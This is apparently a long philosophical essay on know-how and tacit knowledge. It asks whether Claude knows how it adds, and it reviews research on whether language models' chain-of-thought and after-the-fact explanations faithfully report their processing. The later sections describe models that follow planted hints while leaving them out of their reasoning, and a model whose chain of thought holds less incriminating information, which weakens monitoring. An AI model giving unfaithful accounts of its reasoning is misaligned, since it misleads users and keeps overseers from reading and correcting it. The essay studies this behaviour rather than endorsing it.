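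Stanley's reply helps little with a forward pass. The boxer's audience can see at least some of what he does, but if Claude wrote "95, like that", its reader would see only the answer. If Claude wrote out the steps of column addition and said "like this", it would be pointing to a method it hadn't used. It could truthfully say "I did it in whatever way I did it", but a person could say the same about digesting food, so the statement doesn't show knowledge of how to do something.

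### Catching a ball

A false account of how one does something is a bigger problem for intellectualism than no account. A cyclist who can't say how she rides may still know something that she can't put into words. But if she sincerely describes a method she doesn't use, she seems to believe something that conflicts with the fact she is supposed to know. Charles Wallis raised this problem in 2008, citing evidence from psychology that people often give demonstrably false accounts of how they perform tasks.

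In 2016, Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson developed the problem with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, about ball players who believe that they watch the ball the whole time. Their way of catching requires anticipatory saccades, quick eye movements that take their gaze ahead of the ball. If knowing a fact requires believing it, the players don't know that looking ahead of the ball is part of how they catch, even though they know how to catch.

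Players are also wrong about how they decide where to run. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied balls that come straight towards the catcher. What matters is the angle of the catcher's gaze above the horizontal. Suppose the catcher stands still and watches the ball:

- If the ball will fall short, the angle rises and then falls.
- If the ball will go overhead, the angle rises faster and faster towards the end.
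- If the ball will reach the catcher's eyes, the angle keeps rising but ever more slowly, even while the ball itself is coming down.

Fielders run in a way that produces the last of these patterns. A fielder running forward speeds up if the angle starts to fall, and slows down if its rise starts to accelerate. She therefore reaches the right place at the right time without having to work out in advance where the ball will land.

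To find out whether people know this, Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who thought themselves better than average at ball games to imagine a ball thrown from 20 metres away and say how they would know whether to stay, run forward or run back. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, and he was wrong about how catchers use the angle. Some of the others credited experience. The rest said that they looked for the highest point of the ball's flight and stayed put if it was halfway between them and the thrower. They cannot be doing this, because fielders start running in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point, and nothing in their view of the ball marks that point.

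In another experiment, which may be fairer than asking about an imaginary catch, Reed and colleagues had people catch a ball and immediately afterwards choose among descriptions of how their gaze had moved. Many could not pick the right one, and some confidently chose a description that would have guaranteed a miss if they had followed it.

Most good catchers give a false account of how they catch, but they clearly know how to catch. This is a strong reason to reject any theory on which people who give a false account of their method lack know-how. So Claude's false report that it carries a digit is not enough to show that it doesn't know how to add.

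### Where false accounts come from

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which something influenced people's judgements or behaviour, and concluded that people often could not report the influence. They suggested that people can still readily explain their responses because they may be judging what would plausibly have caused such responses, rather than remembering what went on in their minds.

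In one of the studies, as summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, passing shoppers evaluated items of clothing laid out in a row and chose the one furthest to the right far more often than the others. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually all of them denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment in which people failed to notice that their own opinions had changed. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own views and led them to believe that they had freely chosen to do so. Their opinions moved towards what they had written. But when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions, while a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

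Nisbett and Wilson accept that such reports can be right. People name the real cause when it is noticeable and plausible, but they are right because their theory about the cause happens to fit the case. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone has observed their own thinking. The same is true when a language model correctly says it carried a digit, since it might have said so whatever method it had used to add.

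Philosophers still dispute what the study of shoppers, often called the stocking case, shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misidentified what the shoppers were supposed to introspect. One way to develop this objection is to distinguish the reasons for a choice from its causes. A shopper who says she liked the softness of the fabric may be right about what she found attractive, although she is wrong that position made no difference. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't apply to the ball players, who were wrong about how their own eyes moved.

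Choosing the item on the right is also not a skill. Nisbett and Wilson explain how a person can give a fluent false account, but their evidence does not show whether someone who gives such an account of a skill has the knowledge that intellectualists require.

### A true belief beside a false one

An intellectualist can reply that the ball player also has a true belief about her method, which shows in her movements. It isn't odd for her to hold both this belief and the false one if she thinks of the method differently in each. Similarly, the shopper with the leaking bag believed that the person spilling the sugar was making a mess, but not that he himself was.

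The reply depends on what counts as believing something. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* contrasts two approaches. On the first, sincerely endorsing a statement is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. On the second, which the paper favors, people fully believe a statement only if they also live accordingly. In the paper's example, someone might endorse the statement that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid while treating the poor with contempt.

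If endorsement decides what the player believes, she has only the false belief. The reply is more plausible if behaviour decides, because her behaviour supports each belief in different circumstances. When she plays, she moves her eyes ahead of the ball, but when she coaches children, she tells them never to take their eyes off it, and she might bet money that she never takes her own eyes off it.

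Another way out is to deny that knowledge always requires belief. *Knowing Without Believing* (2011) presents five cases in which someone seems to know a fact but does not clearly believe it. For instance, a nervous student might write the correct date in an exam while thinking she is only guessing. An intellectualist could say that the player similarly knows a fact about her method without fully believing it. But the paper sets know-how aside, and the player's case is harder than the student's because the player confidently gives the wrong account.

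### How a model differs from a ball player

Claude gives both its answers and its accounts of how it reached them in text. It might therefore seem to have less excuse for a wrong account than a ball player, who catches with eyes and limbs but has to describe catching in words.

This difference matters less than it seems to. In an example that Nisbett and Wilson take from the psychologist George Miller, someone asks for your mother's maiden name and then asks how you came up with it. You can answer the first question, but to the second you can usually say only that the name came to you. The process that found the name was not a series of words, and the computation that produced "95" is not text either. The shared medium does matter when a model writes out its working, because the steps are then in the text and the model can refer back to them, as people do with their notes.

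A more important difference is where the accounts come from. A model learns to explain addition from explanations that people wrote. People also learn many of their accounts from others, such as the advice to keep one's eye on the ball. But someone who learned column addition at school and uses it can repeat the standard account and be right. Claude gave the same account even though, as far as the tracing shows, its method is quite different. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people's accounts are often correct because a common theory happens to fit, models' accounts should be correct less often when they do things differently from people.

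People's false beliefs about how they catch a ball also don't seem to affect their catching. Reed and colleagues suggest that this is because a catcher who acted on her theory would miss the ball. A model's false account of what it did can affect what it does next, because the account stays in the conversation and becomes part of the input to later passes. Suppose Claude adds two numbers and falsely says that it carried the 1, and the user then asks it to add two longer numbers in the same way, showing each step. Claude will probably write out column addition. Its false account of the first sum would then have helped to produce a second sum that the account describes correctly.

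Some psychologists would object to comparing the two cases. Shanks and St. John suggested that people who speak grammatically but cannot state the rules of grammar might store those rules in something like the weights of a neural network. Nobody can report such weights, so in their view a failure to report them doesn't show that the speaker has unconscious knowledge. Reed and colleagues answer that catching is different, because anyone can tell whether their gaze is going up or down.

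It is not clear which side of this line Claude's adding falls on. Nobody would expect Claude to list its weights, but its method is easy to describe in general terms, since it estimates the sum and finds the last digit exactly. However, we lack evidence that Claude can report a feature such as "near 92" while that feature is active, as people can report raising their eyes. If it can't, its false account is less like the catchers' mistake about their gaze and more like a person's false theory about their own brain cells, which would be even weaker evidence against know-how.

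### "How do you add?" and "How did you add?"

Claude's account may also be a correct answer to a different question, about how people in general add rather than how Claude does. "How to" can have a generic or a first-person reading, and which is more natural depends on the activity. A review of Stanley's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts "Karl knows how to apply for a passport", which is naturally generic, with "Karl knows how to curl his tongue", which is about Karl's own tongue. Addition allows either reading, and the English question "How do you add 36 and 59?" is especially ambiguous because "you" often means "anyone".

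If this question is about how to add in general, column addition is a good answer. "How did you get 95?" is less ambiguous, because it refers to a single event. But a teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants to see why the answer is right. People even give general instructions in the first person, as a television cook might by saying "now I add the eggs" when an assistant added them an hour ago.

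So Claude may have treated a question about its own computation as a request to explain the sum. That would make its reply less of a mistake about itself, but "I carried the 1" would still describe something that, as far as anyone has found, did not happen. A user who believed it would be wrong about how Claude adds.

An experimenter could try to separate the readings by changing the question. The prompt might state that the user already knows how to add, wants to know only what produced this particular answer, and will accept "I don't know". If the model still answered that it had carried a digit, the generic reading would be a poor explanation. If it answered that it couldn't tell, this would fit the idea that it had misunderstood the original question. But the offer to accept "I don't know" might also have prompted that answer, so the experimenter should also try the same prompt after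 sums that the model had worked out in writing, where it ought to describe the written steps.

### What each camp can conclude about Claude

An intellectualist can say that Claude knows how to add if it knows, in the right practical way, that column addition is a way for it to add, even though it used a quick method instead this time. To count the quick method as know-how too, the intellectualist needs a fairly undemanding notion of belief, under which the network's behaviour can show that Claude has a true belief about that method even though its statement about carrying is false.

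An anti-intellectualist in Ryle's tradition does not need any such belief. On this view, Claude knows how to add if it adds intelligently, for instance by adapting to new problems and correcting its mistakes. Describing the method is a separate task, which Claude can do badly while adding well. The false description still matters somewhat to the skill, because Ryle counted finding the source of an error as an exercise of know-how. If Claude's quick answer to a sum were wrong and it looked for a forgotten carry, it would be looking in the wrong place.

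Both camps can therefore accept that a skill may be knowledge even when whoever has it explains it incorrectly, and the ball players give them good reason to. They should also agree that Claude's false statement does not express knowledge of how it reached 95, whatever else Claude knows about addition. The camps disagree about knowing how to add, but knowing how one got 95 on a particular occasion is knowledge of a fact about the past, like knowing how a fire started. Ryle would have had no reason to deny this.

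## Tacit knowledge in neural networks

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it left out the estimate that its quick method relies on. It might still know the rules by which it adds without being able to state them. Philosophers and psychologists often credit people with such tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi popularized the term in writing about human experts, but the discussion of neural networks draws more on linguistics. English speakers say "the old house" and never "old the house", though few can state the rule. In 1965, Noam Chomsky explained such regularities by supposing that speakers tacitly know a grammar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, the rules they might know range from how English combines determiners, adjectives and nouns to principles that hold for every human language.

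### Fodor's little man

Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, extended the idea to skills such as tying one's shoes. Stich and Nichols call this perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining people's behaviour by a theory they cannot consciously access.

Fodor imagines a little man in the head who keeps a library. When someone intends to tie their shoes, the little man takes down a book on it, reads that he should take the left end of the lace in the left hand, and pushes a button on a control panel. Fodor says that the explanation lies in the instructions and that the little man only stands in for psychological mechanisms nobody can yet describe, though the story sounds like the sort Ryle made fun of. A fuller story would give the little man subordinates, such as a foreman in charge of grasping laces and workers who only bend fingers. Because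 each has a simpler job than the one above, the series can end in operations that need no instructions.

His argument for tacit knowledge goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone knows how to do something but cannot explain how.
2. A certain sequence of steps would correctly answer the question of how to do it.
3. The best simulation of this person does the task by running through those steps.
4. So the person tacitly knows that answer.

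The argument depends on what makes a simulation the best one. Column addition and Claude's quick method both give 95, so a program that used either would match Claude's correct answers. W. V. Quine raised this problem against Chomsky in 1970, asking how anyone could tell which of several grammars guides a speaker if all of them fit what the speaker says. For Claude, there is also evidence from experiments in which researchers suppressed some of its features. A good simulation should reproduce those results too, which favours the quick method over column addition.

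If Claude knows how to add, Fodor's argument implies that it tacitly knows that one can add by combining an estimate with an exact last digit. Fodor assumes know-how and explains what it consists in, so his argument cannot show that Claude has any. Without that assumption, the argument would imply that a washing machine has tacit knowledge too, because the steps it runs through would answer the question of how to wash clothes.

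### States cut off from belief

Stephen Stich objected in 1978 that the states behind such skills are too isolated to be beliefs. He called them subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Suppose a speaker's language system uses a certain rule of grammar, and she believes that if English has this rule, Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believed that English has the rule, she would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. She doesn't, because the rule affects only how she produces and understands sentences. Waights Hickman similarly distinguishes knowledge of language that is accessible to reason from tacit states that belong only to part of a speaker's mental machinery.

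Stich's example suggests an experiment. A user could tell Claude to answer in French if it estimates the size of a sum while adding. If Claude answered in English even though tracing showed the usual estimate, its method would be as isolated as the speaker's grammar. The user could also tell Claude to answer in French if the sum is near 92. Claude could probably do this, because the instruction concerns the sum and not how Claude computes it. A system may therefore be able to use the information inside an isolated process for many purposes without having access to information about the process.

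Daniel Dennett raised a different difficulty, also in 1978. He reported that the designer of a chess program had said of a rival program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But the rival's code contained no statement that the queen should come out early, or anything close to it. The tendency resulted from many other computations.

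The example counts against the assumption that every accurate description of what a system "thinks" matches an instruction stored in it. It doesn't show whether the program tacitly knows a rule about queens or merely behaves as if it did. Deciding that requires saying what must be true inside a system for it to tacitly know a rule.

### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies tried to say this in papers from 1987 and 1990, which developed a suggestion by Gareth Evans. Heal (1994) called the 1987 version the best account then available.

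Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which together form a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another might know what the twenty words mean and how to combine them. Both understand the same hundred sentences, so we can't tell them apart by their ordinary use of the language. But if an injury destroyed what the second speaker knew about one name, she would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. The first speaker could lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine.

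Davies's account makes this difference precise. As Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets it out, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if it meets three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's input and output states represent or register something, so one can describe patterns in what they mean.
- Causal systematicity: when several transitions from input to output share such a pattern, a single mechanism in the system is involved in all of them and explains why they share it.
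- Syntactic structure: the inputs that fall under the pattern share some property that causes the system to use that mechanism on them.

"Syntactic" here refers to physical properties of the input states, not to grammar. An example is which units in a network are active. The system needs such a property because a mechanism cannot respond to meaning directly.

Tacit knowledge in this sense lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement that Paris is the capital of France. Conformity requires only the right outputs. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform to both a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils, if the cats in the pictures have both features. Davies's conditions also allow an answer to Quine, because experimenters can change a mechanism and see which outputs change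 together.

Dennett's chess program might meet the conditions for a rule about piece mobility but not for a rule about queens. Suppose the program scores positions higher when its pieces can reach more squares, and this brings the queen out early. If a programmer gave mobility less weight, the queen would stay on its starting square more often, but the bishops and rooks would also move differently. The mechanism would then correspond to the rule about mobility, and the early queen would be a side effect.

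### Why Davies thought networks fail

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations meet the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network represents a thing with a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the inputs about coffee, the network is not guaranteed to process them by the same mechanism. The network therefore also fails to meet the condition of causal systematicity.

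*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a similar view as standard at the time. On that view, a theory of the rules describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but no knowledge of the rules, even tacit, produces that behaviour. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model with two systems, or two aspects of one system, one of which embodies the rules. A language model that answers short sums immediately and works out long ones in columns looks a little like the rogue model.

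Davies's condition seems too strict. A network whose patterns for coffee overlap almost completely fails it, just as a table that lists every answer separately does, even though the network may respond to a new sentence about coffee much as it does to old ones.

### Budding's case for language models

Budding accepts semantic description and causal systematicity as Davies defines them, but weakens the requirement of syntactic structure. The network can represent inputs with similar meanings by lists of numbers that are close together, without the inputs sharing an identical property, as long as this closeness leads it to process them by a shared mechanism. She argues that language models do this through embeddings, the lists of numbers with which they represent words.

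She may not need the weaker condition for the coffee example. Many models, including GPT-J, start with the same embedding for a token wherever it occurs, and the patterns diverge only as later layers incorporate the context. So inputs that share a word can share an identical property at the start. The weaker condition matters more for paraphrases with no distinctive word in common, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark from the 1889 World's Fair". But closeness is a matter of degree, and the pattern for the Eiffel Tower is presumably also fairly close to the pattern for the Brandenburg Gate. The network must treat the two landmarks differently while treating paraphrases alike, and only evidence about its mechanisms can show whether it does.

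Budding takes her main evidence from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They gave a model prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations until it no longer predicted the right word. They then restored the activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Some of those that did were in the middle MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token's activations separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers work like a set of labelled entries, in which the pattern for a subject retrieves what the model has stored about it.

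Next they changed the weights in one such layer so that the pattern for the Eiffel Tower would retrieve Rome. If a single mechanism handles everything about the tower's location, the change should carry over to prompts with different wording without affecting where the model places other landmarks. The edit mostly met both conditions. The model can also draw consequences from an edited fact. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin states that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

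She calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases and others affected unrelated facts, perhaps because the same parts of a network are involved in several processes. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers Meng's method had picked out. An edit may therefore change the answer without changing the mechanism that originally produced it.

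This evidence also falls short of showing tacit knowledge as most people understand it, because the model can state where the Eiffel Tower is. Budding can still call the knowledge tacit because, on her main definition, knowledge is tacit if an observer has to do a good deal of interpreting to find it in the network. The experiments support the claim that one mechanism can lie behind many statements of a fact, but they don't show a model being guided by a rule it cannot state. The adding circuits are better evidence of that.

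### Applying the conditions to addition

Claude's inputs and outputs stand for numbers, so it easily meets the condition of semantic description. The sums 36 + 59 and 76 + 19 share a pattern, since in each a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Claude uses one feature for this combination in several contexts, and replacing that feature changed the answer accordingly, which is good evidence of a common mechanism. The inputs also share features for their last digits, and these activate the mechanism, so Claude seems to meet even Davies's original condition of syntactic structure here.

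There are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and in 81 of them the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Disabling the mechanism for this pair of last digits should make the last digit of the answer unreliable in all 81. In a model that had memorised every answer separately, disabling the entry for 36 + 59 would affect only that sum.

A model that relied on many unrelated heuristics would be a harder case. Nikankin and colleagues found one neuron for results between 150 and 180, which contributes to both 226 − 68 and 190 − 30. A model made up of such neurons would meet Davies's conditions for a narrow pattern about that range, but it would have no mechanism common to all its subtractions.

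| How the model adds | Effect of disabling one mechanism | What it tacitly knows, on Davies's account |
|---|---|---|
| By storing every answer | One sum goes wrong | No pattern in the sums |
| By many unrelated heuristics | Many sums become somewhat less reliable | A collection of narrow patterns |
| By an estimate and an exact last digit | All sums with certain last digits, or of a certain size, are affected | Patterns that together determine the answer, but no rule for carrying |

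Fodor's argument separates the last two models more sharply. The best simulation of Claude follows a method that one could explain to someone who wanted to add. The best simulation of the other model would work through a long list of weighted hints, which hardly explains how to add. On Fodor's argument, only Claude would tacitly know a way to add, whereas on Davies's account both models tacitly know something.

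Even Claude's tacit knowledge may be less general than it looks. If it has a separate feature for each pair of last digits, it knows these combinations one by one, as children do when they learn that 6 and 9 make 15. The groups of neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B may be more general, because each group handles all the sums on its circle.

The patterns in Claude's addition circuit are facts about numbers, such as that adding 6 and 9 gives a 5 in the last place. Even if Claude tacitly knows these facts, they don't include the one that intellectualists think it must know in order to know how to add, which is that its method is a way for it to add.

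### Are the conditions too easy to meet?

A pocket calculator meets all three conditions more clearly than any language model does. Its inputs and outputs stand for numbers, the same key always sends the same signal, and one circuit does all the adding. If meeting the conditions is enough for tacit knowledge, the calculator tacitly knows the rules of addition. Few people would accept that in the usual sense of "knowledge".

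The breadth of the notion of tacit knowledge also causes problems in the debate about how people understand each other's minds. Some philosophers think people apply a tacit theory of psychology, and others think they simulate the other person with their own minds. Robins argues from what tacit knowledge requires that simulation involves it too, and concludes that the debate is less entrenched than it seemed. But a critic could say that a notion that covers both sides explains too little.

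The conditions exclude some systems that perform well, including the model that memorises every sum. Budding deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in a stronger sense. She mentions two worries, that a system may lack the concepts needed to state its rules and that people can use beliefs in many more situations than they can use tacit states. She aims to explain what models do and how to change it, and the term "common mechanism" would serve that purpose almost as well as "tacit knowledge". That is a good reason not to treat her conclusion as settling whether models know how to do anything.

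### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

The conditions can be made more demanding by considering what else the system can do with its information. In 1993, Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge in a system from knowledge available to the system. Karmiloff-Smith had asked children to draw a house that doesn't exist. The younger children could draw ordinary houses fluently, but for this task they mostly just changed the shape or size of a part or left it out. Older children could also add parts from other things, such as wings. Both groups had the knowledge needed to draw a house, but the older children could take that knowledge apart and use the pieces elsewhere.

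Children who have mastered a task go on to represent their procedure in new forms, which other parts of the mind can use and which the children can eventually put into words. Karmiloff-Smith called this change "representational redescription". Clark and Karmiloff-Smith claimed that the networks of their time did nothing like this. Training changed a network to reduce its errors, so once the network succeeded, nothing caused it to reorganise what it had learned. NETtalk, for example, was a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. Its designers analysed its activations and found that it treated vowels and consonants differently, but it could not use that distinction for anything except pronunciation.

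Language models are more flexible than NETtalk. Llama uses the same neurons for sums and for problems about months, so it can use the result of its addition in more than one task. This is only part of what the older children could do, because the model reuses the whole procedure and there is no evidence that it can take it apart.

Claude can also describe column addition, vary the method and apply it to longer numbers. This looks like the last stage of redescription, but for Clark and Karmiloff-Smith the description has to come from the system's own procedure, and Claude probably learned its description from people's explanations. A model that could describe its own procedure would mention the estimate when asked how it got 95. Newer experiments test whether models can report internal states of this kind.

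## How well models describe their own processing

Anthropic's researchers could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku had described its addition wrongly because they had traced how it added. Tracing is slow, so in most experiments on self-description, researchers instead add something to the prompt or training data that reliably changes the model's answers, and check whether the model reports it.

A model's correct report about its own processing may be a good guess, as Nisbett and Wilson argued about people. A careful experiment therefore needs a control predictor, a second system that tries to give the same description from the same outside evidence. A model has privileged access if it can describe itself better than such a system could. If the second system does just as well, the model has not shown privileged access, though its description may still be true and useful.

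### Hints that change a model's answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question too. When that answer was wrong, they wrote a chain of thought arguing for it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern.

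Those models had no special training in long reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models with such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added hints to questions, such as a suggested answer or metadata containing the answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

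These percentages depend heavily on the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the same DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested Chen's six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

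Scoring is also difficult. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too wide to be explained by the scoring method.

A keyword search in the same experiment found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress any mention of it in their answers. The gap may instead arise because final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning before them. In either case, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

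### Leaving out a cause

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread over many components, and any description in words has to leave most of it out. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced such chains of thought with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and one type of hint. The written reasoning was therefore contributing to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

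They also found that a hint can influence the answer partly through the reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is B might lead a model to write arguments for B, which might then lead it to answer B. Its chain of thought would correctly show the arguments leading to the answer but omit the opinion's influence on those arguments.

This is a good reason not to dismiss such a chain of thought as made up afterwards, but a weaker reason to call it faithful, because a reader would still misunderstand why the arguments favour B. According to Barez and colleagues, a faithful chain of thought need only report the critical causes of the answer, but a hint that reverses the answer is surely one of them.

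Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that models mention hints more often if they get more attempts. With 16 attempts per question, a small Gemma model mentioned the professor at least once for close to 90% of the questions. That sounds impressive, but if a model mentions a hint with probability $q$ on each attempt, the probability of at least one mention in 16 is

$$1-(1-q)^{16}.$$

With $q = 0.13$, this is about 89%. Somebody who reads only one chain of thought would still find no mention of the hint most of the time. The result does show that the model can mention the professor, which a single attempt might not reveal. For hints in metadata or in marks beside an option, extra attempts made little difference, so lack of space is a less plausible explanation for those omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, which is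 hard to reconcile with the idea that models leave hints out to save space.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A model can use a simple hint such as "the answer is B" in one forward pass, so it does not need to write about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes tests with harder hints. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote 131 hints to the answers of difficult mathematical problems. One hint was an email exchange that said to solve a brainteaser and add 4. The models could not solve the problems without the hints, so a correct answer meant that they had used the hint.

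When a model needed a chain of thought to work out the clue, it nearly always wrote down the steps or said it was using a clue. METR found only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 such runs. This is the best evidence that chains of thought can be faithful, and it is consistent with how models work, since a model that can't compute a result in one pass has to use the text to reach it.

However, METR's standard doesn't require a model to be truthful about where the steps came from. A model that worked out $7 + 8 \times 2$ from a clue, but wrote that the numbers had come to it in a dream, would pass as long as it showed the multiplication and the addition. When METR checked only whether models mentioned the clue, they often didn't, even when the clue was complex. The written steps reliably showed the calculation but were much less reliable about why the model was doing it.

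A reader can still infer a good deal that the chain of thought doesn't state. METR had another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. A chain of thought can thus be good evidence about a model regardless of what it says.

How much of the calculation happens in the text also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its activations. On easy recall questions, the classifiers could do this long before the written reasoning revealed the answer, so much of the remaining text presented reasoning towards an answer the model had already reached. On hard science questions, the answer emerged as the reasoning progressed. The model changed course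 in its text almost only in responses where the classifiers' predictions also shifted sharply, which suggests these passages usually reflect real uncertainty.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of single steps. They ran the model 50 times from the point just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step $a$ after the text $s$ is

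$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the probability of that answer before the step and $Q$ the probability after it. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing. The second, about the coordinates of a point, raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Nobody could have told this from the wording alone. Other language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but much less well than was possible. Training them for the task helped a lot on solutions with wrong final answers but only a little on those with right ones.

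When Du and colleagues switched on the long-reasoning mode of a small Qwen model, the share of responses likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They draw the less secure conclusion that the model had in effect solved these problems before it began to write. But the model wrote out the remaining reasoning afresh in each of the 50 runs. A model that needs its reasoning and carries it out reliably would also be likely to succeed from the first step.

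Ordinary prompts without planted hints produce unfaithful reasoning too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models write plausible justifications for answers that follow an unstated bias, such as a preference for answering "yes" to a certain kind of question. Models also correct mistakes without saying so. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13, when adding up the sides, so the written steps cannot be how it arrived at 13.

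Researchers still often treat chains of thought as accounts of a model's computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and about 22% made main claims that depended on treating them this way. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning of leading models is usually easy to follow and complete enough for a person to reach the same answer. This is valuable, and is one defence of the practice, but the same is true of Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, which correctly gets 95 by column addition but misdescribes how Claude computed it. Newer models may not be easier to read, either. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

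### Explanations given afterwards

Claude explained its addition after giving the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied this kind of explanation with 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each question came after a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. In three small models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Each model was then asked why it had chosen its answer. When the model had chosen the expert's option, its explanation mentioned the expert in 1.8% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.1% for Qwen3-8B.

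The fact that the explanation doesn't mention the expert's opinion does not show that the computation behind it made no use of that opinion. The network might use the opinion to decide which arguments to write without ever naming it, and the explanation would look the same as if the opinion had played no part.

Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the networks' activations during the explanation. A simple mathematical model could recover the expert's choice from them almost perfectly. This does not show that the network uses that information, so Eftekharizadeh then changed the activations along the direction that encodes the choice and checked whether the explanation's next word became more or less likely.

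In Llama-3.2-3B this had a measurable effect, larger than that of a random direction. Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control, a direction found by the same procedure from data with scrambled labels, which carried no information about what the expert had said. This control produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with the expert's choice.

None of the three models passed the test that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. A fourth model passed on one measure, but this result is hard to interpret because the changes to its activations were unequal in size, and probably larger for the real direction than for the control. The experiment does not show whether the explanations draw on what caused the answers.

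### Tendencies and rules learned from examples

Models do better at describing what they have learned to do in training. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on inputs and outputs of an unknown function. Some could then write a definition of the function, although none of their training examples contained one. Models trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities could identify it as Paris. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

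Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can also describe habits they learned in training. Models trained on examples of risky economic choices described themselves as inclined to take risks, and a model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. The training data contained examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it.

Such descriptions may be easy to guess, but an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues in the same year made guessing harder. They trained models to choose between options, such as flats, by giving randomly chosen weights to qualities such as natural light and quiet. General knowledge about people or chatbots would not tell a model that it gives light three times as much weight as quiet. The models could still report their weights fairly accurately. Training on such reports made them more accurate, including about other kinds of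 choices.

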